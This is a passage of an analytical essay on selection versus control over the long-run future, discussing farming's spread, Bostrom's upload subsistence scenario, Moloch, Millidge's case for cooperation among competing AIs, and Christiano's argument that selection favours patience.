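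Many real cases will fall in between, and another reply suggested dividing the credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It credits each contributor with the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose X never happens if nobody tries and conditions are unfavourable. Its chance is 30% with trying alone, 20% with favourable conditions alone, and 90% with both. Trying adds 30 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so it gets 50 points of the credit. Favourable conditions add 20 or 60, so they get 40.

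This works less well when X needs both, because the Shapley value then always divides the credit equally, even if favourable conditions are common and determined people are rare. The same reply proposed counting how often such ambiguous cases arise, and calling it a win for evolution if most cases are ambiguous. That seems to favour evolution too much, because a world in which trying deserves half the credit for most outcomes is very different from one in which it deserves none.

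### The spread of farming

The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across a continent.

A future can be outside anyone's control without being evolutionary in Assadi's sense. If selection happened to produce exactly what everyone would have chosen, nobody would have controlled the outcome, but Assadi would not call it an evolutionary future. So to show that farming fits Assadi's description, we need evidence that people would have turned it down.

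The evidence on health mostly supports this. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found people getting shorter in 14 separate analyses, from several continents, though in some regions height stayed the same or rose. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a higher risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that come with living in one place. In the most direct comparison, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) set the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans against the heights their genes predicted. Relative to the people before them, people of the early farming period were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected. Adjusting for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 centimetres, which could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). *Multiproxy bioarchaeological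 data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that in many regions farmers and foragers differed less than the classic account suggests.

Farming does not seem to have saved work either. Bowles (2011), in *The cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that foragers got about 50% more calories per hour of work than the first farmers. He attributes farming's early success to its social, military and demographic advantages.

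A way of life can make people worse off and still produce more of them. In *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers*, Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, some of whom have settled down and begun to grow crops. Blood tests on 345 people showed more infections in the settled camps, and more of the children there died. But settled women had enough extra children to leave more survivors. Suppose one woman has five children and loses two, while another has eight and loses four. The second loses a larger share of her children but raises four to the first woman's three. Selection favours the second woman's way of life, regardless of what either woman would have preferred.

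Assadi stresses that farmers tended to win fights over land, but Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, infer from 67 ancient genomes that farmers faced limited competition from foragers along the continental route into Europe. They put the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of how many people were breeding, at about five times the foragers'. Few foragers seem to have learned farming from their neighbours. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimate that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in a given year. Farming moved across Europe at about a kilometre a year mainly because farmers had children who moved on to new land. This makes the case look even more like selection, since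 it suggests that farmers mostly outgrew the foragers without needing to conquer or persuade them.

Western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, is a partial exception. *Out-of-Anatolia* (2025), based on 30 new ancient genomes, describes local foragers adopting farming practices, alongside migrants from the east. The foragers presumably had reasons for doing so, but they were choosing how to feed themselves, not what Europe would look like three thousand years later.

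By the test for control, then, each farmer controlled her own field, since it might have stayed wild for a while if she had wanted to forage. But no one controlled whether farming spread across the continent. If one village had gone back to foraging, the next village's children would have farmed its land, and a band that wanted Europe to stay wild could not have kept it so. Europe might have stayed wild if everyone there had wanted that at once, but Europeans as a group were not an agent, because nothing brought their aims together.

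### Human command of the planet

*Intelligence or Evolution?* cites *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, for the view that cultural evolution may explain humanity's power over the planet better than individual intelligence, which is the usual explanation. People copy what others do, practices that work tend to spread, and each generation inherits more than any one person could have invented.

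One of Henrich's examples is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. People in the Amazon who live on it make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and resting it over several days. Someone who took a shortcut could remove the bitter taste and still poison herself over many years, so it is very hard for one person to work out the recipe, or even to see why each step is there.

If Henrich is right, selection among practices explains where much of human ability came from. It doesn't follow that selection determines what people do with that ability. A cook who follows a method nobody designed, and doesn't know why she washes the cassava, can still decide whether to make bread or beer.

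But people also learn from their culture what to want. If societies that prize large families or large armies outgrow the others, selection acts on aims as well as on methods. People still get credit under the test for achieving inherited aims, since they don't have to have chosen them. Over a thousand years, though, the result also depends on whether earlier generations could have stopped those aims from spreading if they had wanted to. Mostly they could not, for the same reason that no band of foragers could keep Europe wild.

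It is also possible to have a large effect without having control. Bacteria changed the atmosphere by releasing oxygen, and humans are changing it by releasing carbon dioxide, but nobody aimed at either result. People aimed at warm houses and fast journeys. Assadi suggests that the danger from climate change, like that from nuclear weapons, is partly a problem of collective action, in which each actor does what suits it and the combined result suits hardly anyone. By contrast, smallpox is gone because governments and doctors set out to eradicate it. Humans sometimes control what happens to the whole planet, but so far only through individual projects.

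### Resource share

Counting copies leaves out what the copies can do, and the test for control requires imagining histories that never happened. Resource share is an intermediate measure, because making copies and carrying out plans both take resources, and a type that holds many could use them for either.

A type's resource share depends on how many members it has and how much each one holds. If xᵢ is its share of the population, as before, and cᵢ is what its average member holds, then its resource share is

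rᵢ = xᵢcᵢ / (x₁c₁ + x₂c₂ + …)

Suppose a trillion workers hold one unit of energy each and their owner holds three trillion. The workers make up almost the whole population, but the owner holds 75% of the resources. In a Malthusian condition, however, population has grown until the typical member has only enough to survive and reproduce. If all types have sunk to that level and need the same amount to live, each type's share of the resources equals its share of the population.

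It seems best to say that whoever can redirect a resource holds it. A worker's computer uses electricity and a chicken eats grain, but the computer's owner can switch it off and the farmer can sell the grain. This definition brings back part of the idea of control, but only control over particular things, not over how the world turns out.

A large share of resources doesn't guarantee control. If a hundred thousand rival owners hold 90% of the world's wealth, and each has to spend their share on keeping up with the others, perhaps none of them can control what happens. Control doesn't always require owning resources, either. Someone who leaves her fortune to build telescopes owns nothing after her death, but her trustees may carry out her wishes for centuries.

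The table compares five cases on all three measures. The last two rows describe a firm in a competitive market that runs on a million copies of one engineer. The owner pays the copies just enough to keep them running, and she can replace them.

| | Number | Resource share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | About 8 billion, far fewer than bacteria | Only 0.01% of life's carbon, but much of the fertile land | High over many separate projects, low over their combined effect |
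| Bacteria | By far the most numerous of the five | About 13% of life's carbon, and places where little else can live | None, unless a cell's responses to its surroundings count as aims |
| Chickens | The most numerous species of bird | Very small, since farmers decide where the grain goes | Almost none, even over how many chickens there are |
| The firm's owner | One | Most of the firm's wealth, but little of the market's | High over what the firm makes this year, low over what the industry becomes |
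| The owner's copied workers | Nearly every mind in the firm | Small, since they earn only what they need to run | Low while she can replace them, high if she cannot |

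## The argument that self-copying minds will displace all others

A firm staffed by copies of one engineer can pay each copy just enough to keep it running, because the firm can always make another. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered what would happen if nearly every mind lived under those conditions. He presented the loss of minds like ours as a serious possibility, not a forecast, in response to people who assume that evolution tends towards ever more valuable forms of life.

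### From fast copying to subsistence

The argument has five steps:

1. What humans want no longer matches what would leave the most descendants.
2. Minds that run as software could double in number in days.
3. Expansion into space brings in resources only polynomially, meaning in proportion to a fixed power of time such as t³, while copying grows exponentially.
4. Unless something restrains copying, the population therefore outgrows its resources, and incomes fall to subsistence.
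5. At subsistence, any trait that costs something without helping its bearer reproduce will disappear.

What people want often differs from what would maximize their fitness. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his free time donating sperm, and hardly any men do. Our ancestors didn't need to want descendants, because wanting sex and being fond of babies had much the same effect until people had reliable contraception. Selection has had only a few generations to respond to that change. Present human tastes are left over from an older environment, so their existence is poor evidence that they will last.

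The gap between the two growth rates follows from the speed of light. After t years, settlers can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If every region holds the same amount of matter, their resources grow in proportion to t³. That is a growth rate of 3/t a year, which comes to 1% after 300 years and only 0.01% after 30,000. If the population grows at a constant rate r, then

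resources per head ∝ t³ × e^(−rt)

This rises until t = 3/r and then falls. At 1% growth a year, the turning point comes after 300 years. If the population doubles every day, it comes in the first week. Faster copying therefore only brings the date forward, and any steady growth rate above zero would eventually have the same result.

Better technology could get more out of each star, but only up to a limit. Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, calculates that an income that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. An income that started at one dollar would exceed one dollar per atom after roughly 23,000 years.

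Small luxuries matter at subsistence because they reduce the number of copies a worker can fund. Suppose the typical worker in a huge population of uploads earns just enough to replace itself once a year. If a trillion of these workers spend 1% of their income on music, they leave an average of 0.99 replacements each. Even if nobody dislikes music, only about 43 million of them remain after a thousand years, and the expected number falls below one after about 2,750 years.

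### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

Bostrom describes two ways this could end. In the first, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, people learn to detach parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of others. An upload that needs arithmetic rents a module that does only arithmetic. Later it rents one for language, and eventually one that manages its affairs according to its goals. Some uploads prefer to keep doing their own arithmetic, but they are less productive and are gradually outcompeted.

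Combining abilities in a package the size of a human mind may be efficient only because brains can't swap parts. If so, the economy might come to consist of specialised modules, some of them very intelligent, with no conscious beings anywhere. Bostrom likens this to a society without inhabitants.

In this scenario, an upload's goals could still direct its wealth after its mind is gone, much as a will directs an estate, if the managing module it hired follows those goals. But goals would then compete too, because an estate set up to buy more computers would outgrow one set up to hold concerts.

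In the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes human life worth living. People joke, dance, fall in love and play games partly because these habits once helped their ancestors reproduce. If minds that did endless repetitive work made more copies of themselves, selection would remove the taste for anything else.

The workers would not necessarily be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers against imagining themselves in the worker's place, since most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again. An employer who can choose one person to copy a billion times may well choose someone who loves the job. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, adds that an upload would be free of some present sources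 of unhappiness, such as injury. Much depends on whether happiness helps a mind work harder, which nobody knows. The summary also notes that very short lives might suit some jobs, so an employer might make a copy for one task and then switch it off.

Hanson also expects most distant descendants to live near subsistence, but thinks they will be "basically happy". He and Bostrom disagree less about the economics than about which kind of mind will be cheapest to run.

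### Dying out, or keeping a shrinking share

Bostrom calls an agent eudaemonic if it keeps consciousness and activities valued for their own sake. He points out that if rivals outcompete such agents, the agents might either die out or survive while their share of the population shrinks towards zero.

With a 1% handicap, the music lovers disappear in a full world but can multiply while resources are still growing. If resources double each round, so that an ordinary worker leaves two copies and a music lover leaves 1.98, then after a hundred rounds there are nearly 5 × 10²⁹ times as many music lovers as before, although their ratio to everyone else has fallen by nearly two-thirds. Once growth ends, the handicap eliminates them unless something protects what they already own. A music lover with secure title to a moon and enough sunlight could live there indefinitely, while others took all the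 new resources.

Eudaemonic agents lose in number and in share of resources whether they die out or only dwindle. But if they survive, even a small share of a very large total can be a lot of resources. A billionth of the Milky Way's stars is at least a hundred stars, which is more than humanity has ever used.

Control is less closely tied to population. The owner in the telescope world is outnumbered a trillion to one and still decides what the trillion build. The lord of a musical moon decides what happens there but has almost no say elsewhere. Being outnumbered therefore means losing control over the whole only if nobody can decide which minds get copied. This is why Bostrom's remedies rely on coordination, and ultimately on a singleton.

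### How well the steps hold up

The historical evidence for a fall to subsistence is weak. According to a historian's post, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the world's population has grown more or less continuously since people began to farm, and Malthus's limits take so long to bind that they hardly matter. Plagues such as the Black Death cut dense populations sharply, but according to the post they were only loosely linked to a shortage of resources. Continuous growth alone doesn't refute Malthus, since better farming could have fed more people at the same low standard of living. The stronger evidence against him is that people in rich countries have had fewer children, not more.

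These failures may not carry over to software. An economist commenting at Econlib calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but accepts that it would apply once people could copy minds. In the book discussed there, Hanson expects wages to fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs a copied mind. If a copied mind earns more than that, someone can profit by making another.

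Low birth rates may not last, even among humans. Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian community with large families, who grow much faster than their neighbours. If one person in ten thousand belonged to a group that grew 3% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, the group would become a majority in a little over three centuries.

This assumes that the children stay in the group. If each couple has eight children but four-fifths of the children leave as adults, only 1.6 per couple remain, and the group shrinks. Parents pass on their genes more reliably than their wish for a large family. But a copied mind has all the beliefs and desires of the original from the start, so copying would remove an obstacle that now slows the growth of such groups.

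A reader of Hanson's essay objected to a different assumption, that everyone will be free to reproduce. Rulers have reason to restrict reproduction where it causes them trouble, so the reader expected some regions to be crowded and others to hold creatures that either don't want to multiply or can't. Hanson had already made an exception for "strong central controls", but local controls would protect only the places that have them. Those places would still have to keep out the settlers that crowded regions go on sending.

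Falling wages also affect owners and workers differently. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technical progress may hold human wages up for a while but will probably slow. Resources like land and energy, which investment can't expand, would then limit output, and human wages could plausibly fall below what a person needs to live. But in the same economy, someone who owns scarce land or a power station might become very rich. The argument that minds will end up at subsistence is strongest for those that have only their labour to sell.

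### Might art survive as a signal?

Selection removes burdensome traits only if they bring no reproductive advantage, and some do bring one. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, but only a healthy bird can grow and carry one, so it is a sign of health that is hard to fake. Human music, humour and art may have begun similarly, as proof of a quick mind and spare energy. If uploads also had to prove their qualities to partners and employers, they might keep making music, jokes and art.

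Bostrom has three reasons for doubting this. Extravagant displays in nature often serve to attract mates, which self-copying software doesn't need. There may also be less wasteful kinds of proof. A bank deciding on a loan looks at statements and title deeds, not at the applicant's watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind's code or test it in a simulation. Finally, not all extravagant display is worth preserving. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of Canada, rival chiefs competed for status by destroying their own wealth.

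The most serious problem seems to be that uploads could prove their abilities more easily. An upload that can show an employer a certified record of its abilities has no professional reason to learn the violin. It might still learn for pleasure, but this would take time and resources without helping it professionally.

### The dream time

If Bostrom is right about subsistence, the present is an unusual moment. Hanson calls it "the dream time", after the Aboriginal Australian belief in a founding era that established the values and laws of everything since. Income has lately grown faster than population, so people are rich enough to hold mistaken beliefs and impractical values without much harm to themselves. He thinks our distant descendants will resemble our foraging ancestors more than they do us. He expects them to live near subsistence in scattered local cultures, change slowly and behave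 in ways that suit their circumstances.

His list of our follies includes art and charity as well as advertising and useless medicine. He argues that humans evolved to spend more on leisure, morals and patriotism in good times, because reputation and allies were among the few investments that would last until the bad times. By our ancestors' standards, our whole era is a very good time. When it ends, a return to adaptive behaviour might eliminate much that people now admire, along with the delusions.

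However, Hanson writes that the dreamers may still shape history through a few choices made in this period, such as those about nuclear weapons or global warming, which could permanently change the options open to later generations. People who live while selection is weak might therefore have more control over the long run than anyone after them. He also imagines later tragedies about people who foresaw the "slow stable adaptive eons" and failed to prevent them.

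In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson looks back on the essay and says he had noticed that selection among cultures had weakened, but not that cultures were also changing faster from within. He also hadn't thought much about how hard and painful it might be for selection to return. The first omission matters to anyone who hopes to use the dream time to preserve present values, because ending competition would not be enough if those values are already drifting.

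### "Meditations on Moloch"

The best-known statement of the worry is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names the process after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name to describe outcomes that look like the work of a malevolent ruler, though nobody is in charge.

In one of Alexander's examples, the first rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. Their descendants fill the island, and food runs short. Then one sect gives up art to search for food and raises more young, until there are no artists left. Alexander thinks that whenever someone can gain an edge by sacrificing something of value, those who do so prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. In the end, everyone left has made the sacrifice, and they are no more competitive relative to each other than before.

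*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, recounts another example, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution, but each farm's pollution reduces every farm's profit by $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who removes his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999. If all the others remove theirs too, every farm again earns nothing.

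The rats and the fish farmers have different problems. The farmers are the same people throughout, and an enforceable contract would immediately make all of them better off. On the island, selection has replaced one kind of rat with another, so by the time all the rats are hungry, there may be none left that want the art back. Bostrom's argument concerns a problem like the rats', so evidence that people often solve problems like the farmers' is only a partial answer to it.

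Alexander sees four things that hold the process back. There may be resources to spare, as in Hanson's dream time. Bodies have limits, so an employer who never lets workers sleep gets less work out of them. Firms and politicians often have to please customers and voters to win. People can also coordinate, through governments and other means. He expects technology to weaken the first three, for instance by creating workers who need no sleep, and doubts that coordination will keep up.

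*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people are better at escaping such traps than Alexander allows. He imagines a country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the rules require citizens to kill anyone who refuses or objects. It suggests that someone would complain at dinner, his family would not kill him, and dissent would spread between households. It also argues that most real dilemmas come up repeatedly between the same people, that rival companies sometimes merge instead of fighting, and that people, unlike evolution, can see a disaster coming. Even the rats could agree to limit their families, or each keep a private plot, if they respected one another's property.

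These answers work well for present-day humans, who have families and friends and often keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. But Bostrom and Alexander fear that competition will remove these traits. The answers therefore succeed against their argument only if loyalty and trust are competitive.

### Millidge's case for competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 that values can survive fierce competition. He was answering Alexander's fear as it applies to a world of trillions of competing AI systems. He began with plankton, which compete fiercely yet remain enormously varied, partly because of frequency-dependent selection. He admitted that plankton presumably have no values, so his main evidence is human beings. Our ancestors evolved under Malthusian competition, which produced creatures who love their friends.

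His explanation is that a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours whatever holds a group together. Affection helps animals find partners who will come to their aid. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Human societies then turned such drives into ideas like duty and justice, which they could teach to children. Millidge even includes liberalism, because it allows people who disagree to work together, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries liberal societies outcompeted most of the others.

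Millidge therefore disagrees with Alexander and Hanson, who think abundance protects art and kindness from competition. He thinks that without competition, values mostly drift at random, and that most random changes are for the worse.

Cooperative values do not evolve everywhere, and Millidge lists six conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
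- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating is possible, so there is a use for values that discourage it.
- Agents meet repeatedly, remember what others did and have reputations to lose.
- They can communicate well enough to reach agreements.
- They have limited computing power, so they follow general rules such as "do not steal" instead of working out in each case whether theft would pay.

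The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, can be used to calculate when repeated meetings make cooperation worthwhile. In any single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. For example, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, they play again with probability p. Against a partner who cooperates until cheated and then cheats in every later round, someone who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total. Someone who always cheats gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating therefore earns at least as many points on average when p is one half or more.

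Millidge recommends a gentler strategy, forgiving tit-for-tat. In its standard form, a player starts by cooperating, then copies the partner's last move but forgives some defections. His claim that this is optimal is too strong, because the best strategy depends on what the other players do. But he is right that honesty can be advantageous when players will interact for long enough.

This raises a difficulty for the world Bostrom describes, because a copy that exists for one afternoon has almost no future dealings to protect. It might behave well only if others hold its original, or its fellow copies, responsible for what it does.

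### How AI societies might fail the conditions

Millidge himself gives several reasons why AI societies might not meet his conditions. One is that differences in power could become very large. He notes that coalitions matter when one agent is stronger than any other but weaker than all the others combined. An AI with 30% of the world's resources might still have to bargain with seventy others that hold 1% each, but one with 90% might not.

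AI systems might also want fewer things than people do. Two humans who disagree about politics can still trade, because both want food, company and a quiet street. If one immortal machine cares only about paperclips and another only about staplers, they have much less to offer each other.

Other failures would leave cooperation intact but remove the values that grew up around it. If AIs could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and nobody would need a sense of honour. With enough computing power, they could also calculate the best moment to betray a partner instead of following a rule against betrayal. If they found that betrayal was never worthwhile, their society would be peaceful, but its members would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

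Finally, AIs might merge, which would break the usual assumption that the number of agents is fixed. Millidge argues that human empires stay limited in size largely because rulers can't trust their subordinates. A pharaoh has to send a general, who may try to take the throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of its own mind. Minds might then join into much larger ones, as cells once joined into bodies, and the largest might become a singleton. He hopes it would have fairly decent values, because nobody would join a mind whose aims they found unacceptable. One reader of the talk pointed out that a merger may need much less agreement than this. If a mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power joined one that wants paperclips, the merged mind would care 1% about staples, so the joiner would keep a little control even though it no longer counted as a separate mind.

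Parts of a merged mind might also start copying themselves for their own benefit, which Millidge calls "mind cancer". Distance would make this harder to prevent. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star system, so a copy sent there would have to act alone and might develop different aims.

Other readers doubted that Millidge had shown how the values people care about would survive. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's sake from treating someone as a friend because it is useful. An agent of the second kind will drop the friendship when it stops being useful, and doesn't need to be superintelligent to notice when that happens. Even the least clever person changes thousands of habits as circumstances change. If this is right, limited computation protects kindness much less than Millidge supposes. Another reader observed that companies have reputations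 and keep contracts, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. A third pointed out that humans cooperate mainly with those of similar power, and have not treated other animals well.

Millidge largely agreed, in a reply that appears to be his own. He claims only that competition can produce goodness, and that it did in human evolution. He still thinks many starting points may lead to cooperation, but accepts that this cooperation might not include humans or preserve the values they consider good.

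## The argument that any long-range aim competes equally well

Millidge hopes that kindness will survive because it is useful in competition, but Christiano argued in his 2013 essay that values can survive without being useful. An agent that cares about the distant future will compete hard whatever its aim, because it will get nothing unless it, or a successor with the same aim, still exists and has resources when the time comes.

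Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the first agent spent everything she had on making people happy now, the second would expand unchecked and leave no room for happy people later. So she gathers resources, defends them and raises successors who share her aim, just as he does, and puts off creating most of the happy people until her share is secure. She might also join with others to stop him. Selection acts on what agents do, and these two do much the same things while the contest lasts, so selection can't favour his aim over hers.

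In the replicator equation, all far-sighted types have the same fitness, whatever their aims, so none gains on the others. If one starts with 30% of the resources and another with 70%, they will still have those shares in a million years. The argument therefore implies that good values will keep their initial share but not increase it.

The uploads in Bostrom's scenario who spend 1% of their income on music die out because they spend it every year, although their fate seems to contradict the argument. An upload that loved music just as much but reinvested everything, planning one enormous concert for after the contest, would be at no disadvantage. This requires the contest to end. If rivals could always overrun anyone who stopped to play music, a far-sighted music lover would survive but have to postpone the concert forever.

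### Why evolution seems to have favoured selfishness

Nothing in the history of life looks much like this. Christiano gives two reasons, one of which is that animals mostly pursue short-term goals. A hen eats because she is hungry, not to benefit hens a thousand years from now. When animals act only on immediate drives, selection has to favour some drives over others.

Christiano sees something similar in human organisations. A company that wants to grow opens new branches, while a charity might feed more people in the long run if it spent ten years only raising money. But the charity's staff joined to feed people, and by the end of those ten years it might have become a different charity.

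The other reason is that people can't pass on their values faithfully. Parents who care about the far future can't ensure that their children will. A foundation has to hire new staff, and their views gradually pull its aims back towards those of the people available for hire. Suppose all the original staff share the founder's aim, and the proportion who share it falls by a fifth with each generation. After ten generations, only about 11% still share it. This is value drift, a change in what agents or their successors aim at that the earlier agents did not choose. It can happen without selection. Tomasik points out that human values keep changing a great deal even though, with a few exceptions such as religious rules on birth control, the changes have little effect on who leaves more descendants.

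Machines might remove both obstacles, since they could plan over long periods and copy their aims exactly. Christiano thinks the ability to choose the next generation's values directly may be the most fundamental change from machine intelligence. But his argument applies only once such planners exist. Christiano agreed with a reader who pointed out that values could change in important ways before then, especially during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle it, though he was not 90% sure.

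### Selection for patience

If selection doesn't distinguish between far-sighted agents, it still distinguishes between far-sighted agents and the rest. Christiano concludes that what selection favours is patience.

Suppose two families each have $1,000 and earn a return of 5% a year. The patient family spends 1% of its fortune each year, so the fortune grows by 4%. The impatient family spends 4%, so its fortune grows by 1%. After 200 years, the ratio between them is

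(1.04 / 1.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 349

The patient family then has about $2.55 million and the impatient one about $7,300. The patient family spends a quarter as much as the impatient one at first, but after 48 years it spends more.

Christiano expects the same pattern outside finance. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and they may use their political influence to shape the next century's government rather than to win this year's disputes. He calls this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future.

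There is some historical evidence for it. Stefanski and Trew (2022), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, try to explain why real interest rates fell from 11 or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3% today. A standard formula in economics is

r = g − log β

Here r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The discount factor β measures patience. A β of 0.9 means that a benefit next year counts 90% as much as the same benefit now. Growth was close to zero before 1800, so an interest rate of 11% implies a β of about 0.90. Growth then sped up, which should have raised interest rates, but they kept falling. On this formula, people must have become more patient.

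Longer lives can't explain the early part of the decline, since life expectancy hardly changed until the nineteenth century. Stefanski and Trew propose that patient people had more children, who inherited their patience. In their model, which they fit to survey data on how patience varies today, this accounts for most of the decline. But the main model assumes that children inherit their parents' patience exactly, and the direct evidence that patient people have more children is limited, coming mainly from a study of families in Bangladesh, a German survey and comparisons between countries. This patience is also mostly concern for one's own family, which is quite different from caring about the universe in a million years.

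In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differed in patience would end up with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that new people keep entering with no wealth. In some cases the most patient people end up with all the capital, as Ramsey expected, but public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can shift the economy to a state in which less patient people own some too. Most modern states have at least two of these policies, so ordinary politics may be enough to stop the most patient from owning everything.

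### Why the patient have not won already

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson observes that returns on investment have long been much higher than economic growth rates. Cities, churches and nations could therefore have bought influence over the future cheaply by investing patiently, yet they save surprisingly little.

Hanson considers three explanations. One is that genes may still govern how much people care about the future. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so selection would lead the parent to value a benefit to the child half as much as a benefit to itself. If a generation lasts 25 years, this comes to a discount of about 2.8% a year, which Hanson thinks is not a bad approximation to actual rates of return. One reader replied that ageing explains the discount better, because people have little reason to save for when they are old.

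Alternatively, people may be bad at long-term plans. Projects that cost more than a billion dollars account for 8% of world production, and they usually finish late, exceed their budgets and deliver less than promised. Fortunes rarely survive the founder's grandchildren. An institution that has learned not to trust its members with a large fund may be wise to spend it.

Hanson favours the explanation that cultures are learning to plan, but slowly. They already accept short-term losses for long-term gains in a few areas, such as teaching religion to children. *Long Views Are Coming*, another of his posts, describes how much selection it took before farmers reliably planned a year ahead, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations now plan a few years ahead. Planners have little to fear if longer plans fail, since someone can make a comfortable career out of a fifty-year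 plan that goes wrong after she retires. If competition lasts long enough, Hanson expects it to produce units that plan well over long periods, and he would welcome them.

He agrees with Christiano about the direction of selection, but his evidence suggests that caring about the future is not enough. If long plans usually fail, a family that invests in one will lose to a family that lives from year to year.

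### Shrewd rivals and immortal egoists

Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan far ahead may keep some power, but doubts that a very long horizon gives them much advantage over shrewd people who plan for the short term. Companies and rich people already strongly influence governments, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them.

The two families show how this could be true. With a 5% return, the fortune of a family that spends 0.01% of it each year grows at 4.99%, and the fortune of a family that spends nothing grows at 5%. The second fortune would take about 7,000 years to double relative to the first. No one can be much more patient than a rival that already reinvests nearly everything, whatever its reason for doing so. Tomasik's doubt is convincing for the next few centuries, but weaker for a contest that lasts a million years, in which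 even a gap of 0.01 percentage points would be decisive.

His other objection doesn't weaken with time. Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself to die out, at least if "oneself" is defined narrowly. But an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about events millions of years away. Selection for patience would then eliminate only short-sighted selfishness.

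Tomasik expects altruism to remain a minority value, about as common among the powerful as it is today. He also thinks much of our present compassion may disappear, because it comes from emotions that don't help people gain power. He makes these predictions partly because he distrusts theory, since people can often argue convincingly for opposite conclusions.

### Crawford's fanatics

Patience can also serve terrible aims. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides Christiano's case into three premises:

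- People who care most about the future will have a disproportionate influence on it.
- Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, by his standards.
- If both of these are true, the future will be good.

Crawford thinks we should not be confident in any of them. He disputes the second by pointing out that Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have also cared strongly about the future. He uses the replicator equation to model what happens if such a group spreads faster than the people he calls aligned longtermists, who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values.

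The aligned group starts with 1% of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.5 per time step. The fanatics start with only 0.2% but spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The equation then gives these shares:

| Time steps | Aligned | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | less than 0.01% |

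The aligned group grows while it is mostly replacing people who don't care about the future. Its share peaks at just over 20%, and then it loses nearly all of its gains to the fanatics.

This result follows directly from the rates Crawford chose, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever. He also gives an example in which the aligned group beats ten fanatical groups, even though a different one spreads faster than it at each step. Each fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2 for one step and 0.8 for the other nine. Its average is 0.92, so the aligned group wins with a steady 1.5. A movement that surges in a crisis and then collapses is therefore less of a threat than it appears in its best years.

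If the fanatics in the table had also spread at 1.5, they could not have overtaken the aligned group, which started out five times as large and would have ended up with five-sixths of the population. The model's outcome therefore depends heavily on whether Christiano is right that far-sighted agents compete equally well, but the model doesn't refute his claim.

Crawford also disputes the premise about influence. A politician who wants only to win the next election may abandon a climate treaty and change the world for centuries. This isn't control in the sense used here, because the politician wasn't aiming at the distant result. If many such accidents shape the future, they reduce patient agents' control over it without giving impatient agents more.

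### The strategy-stealing assumption

The claim that good values carry no built-in handicap is now usually called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical argument that in some two-player games, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy.

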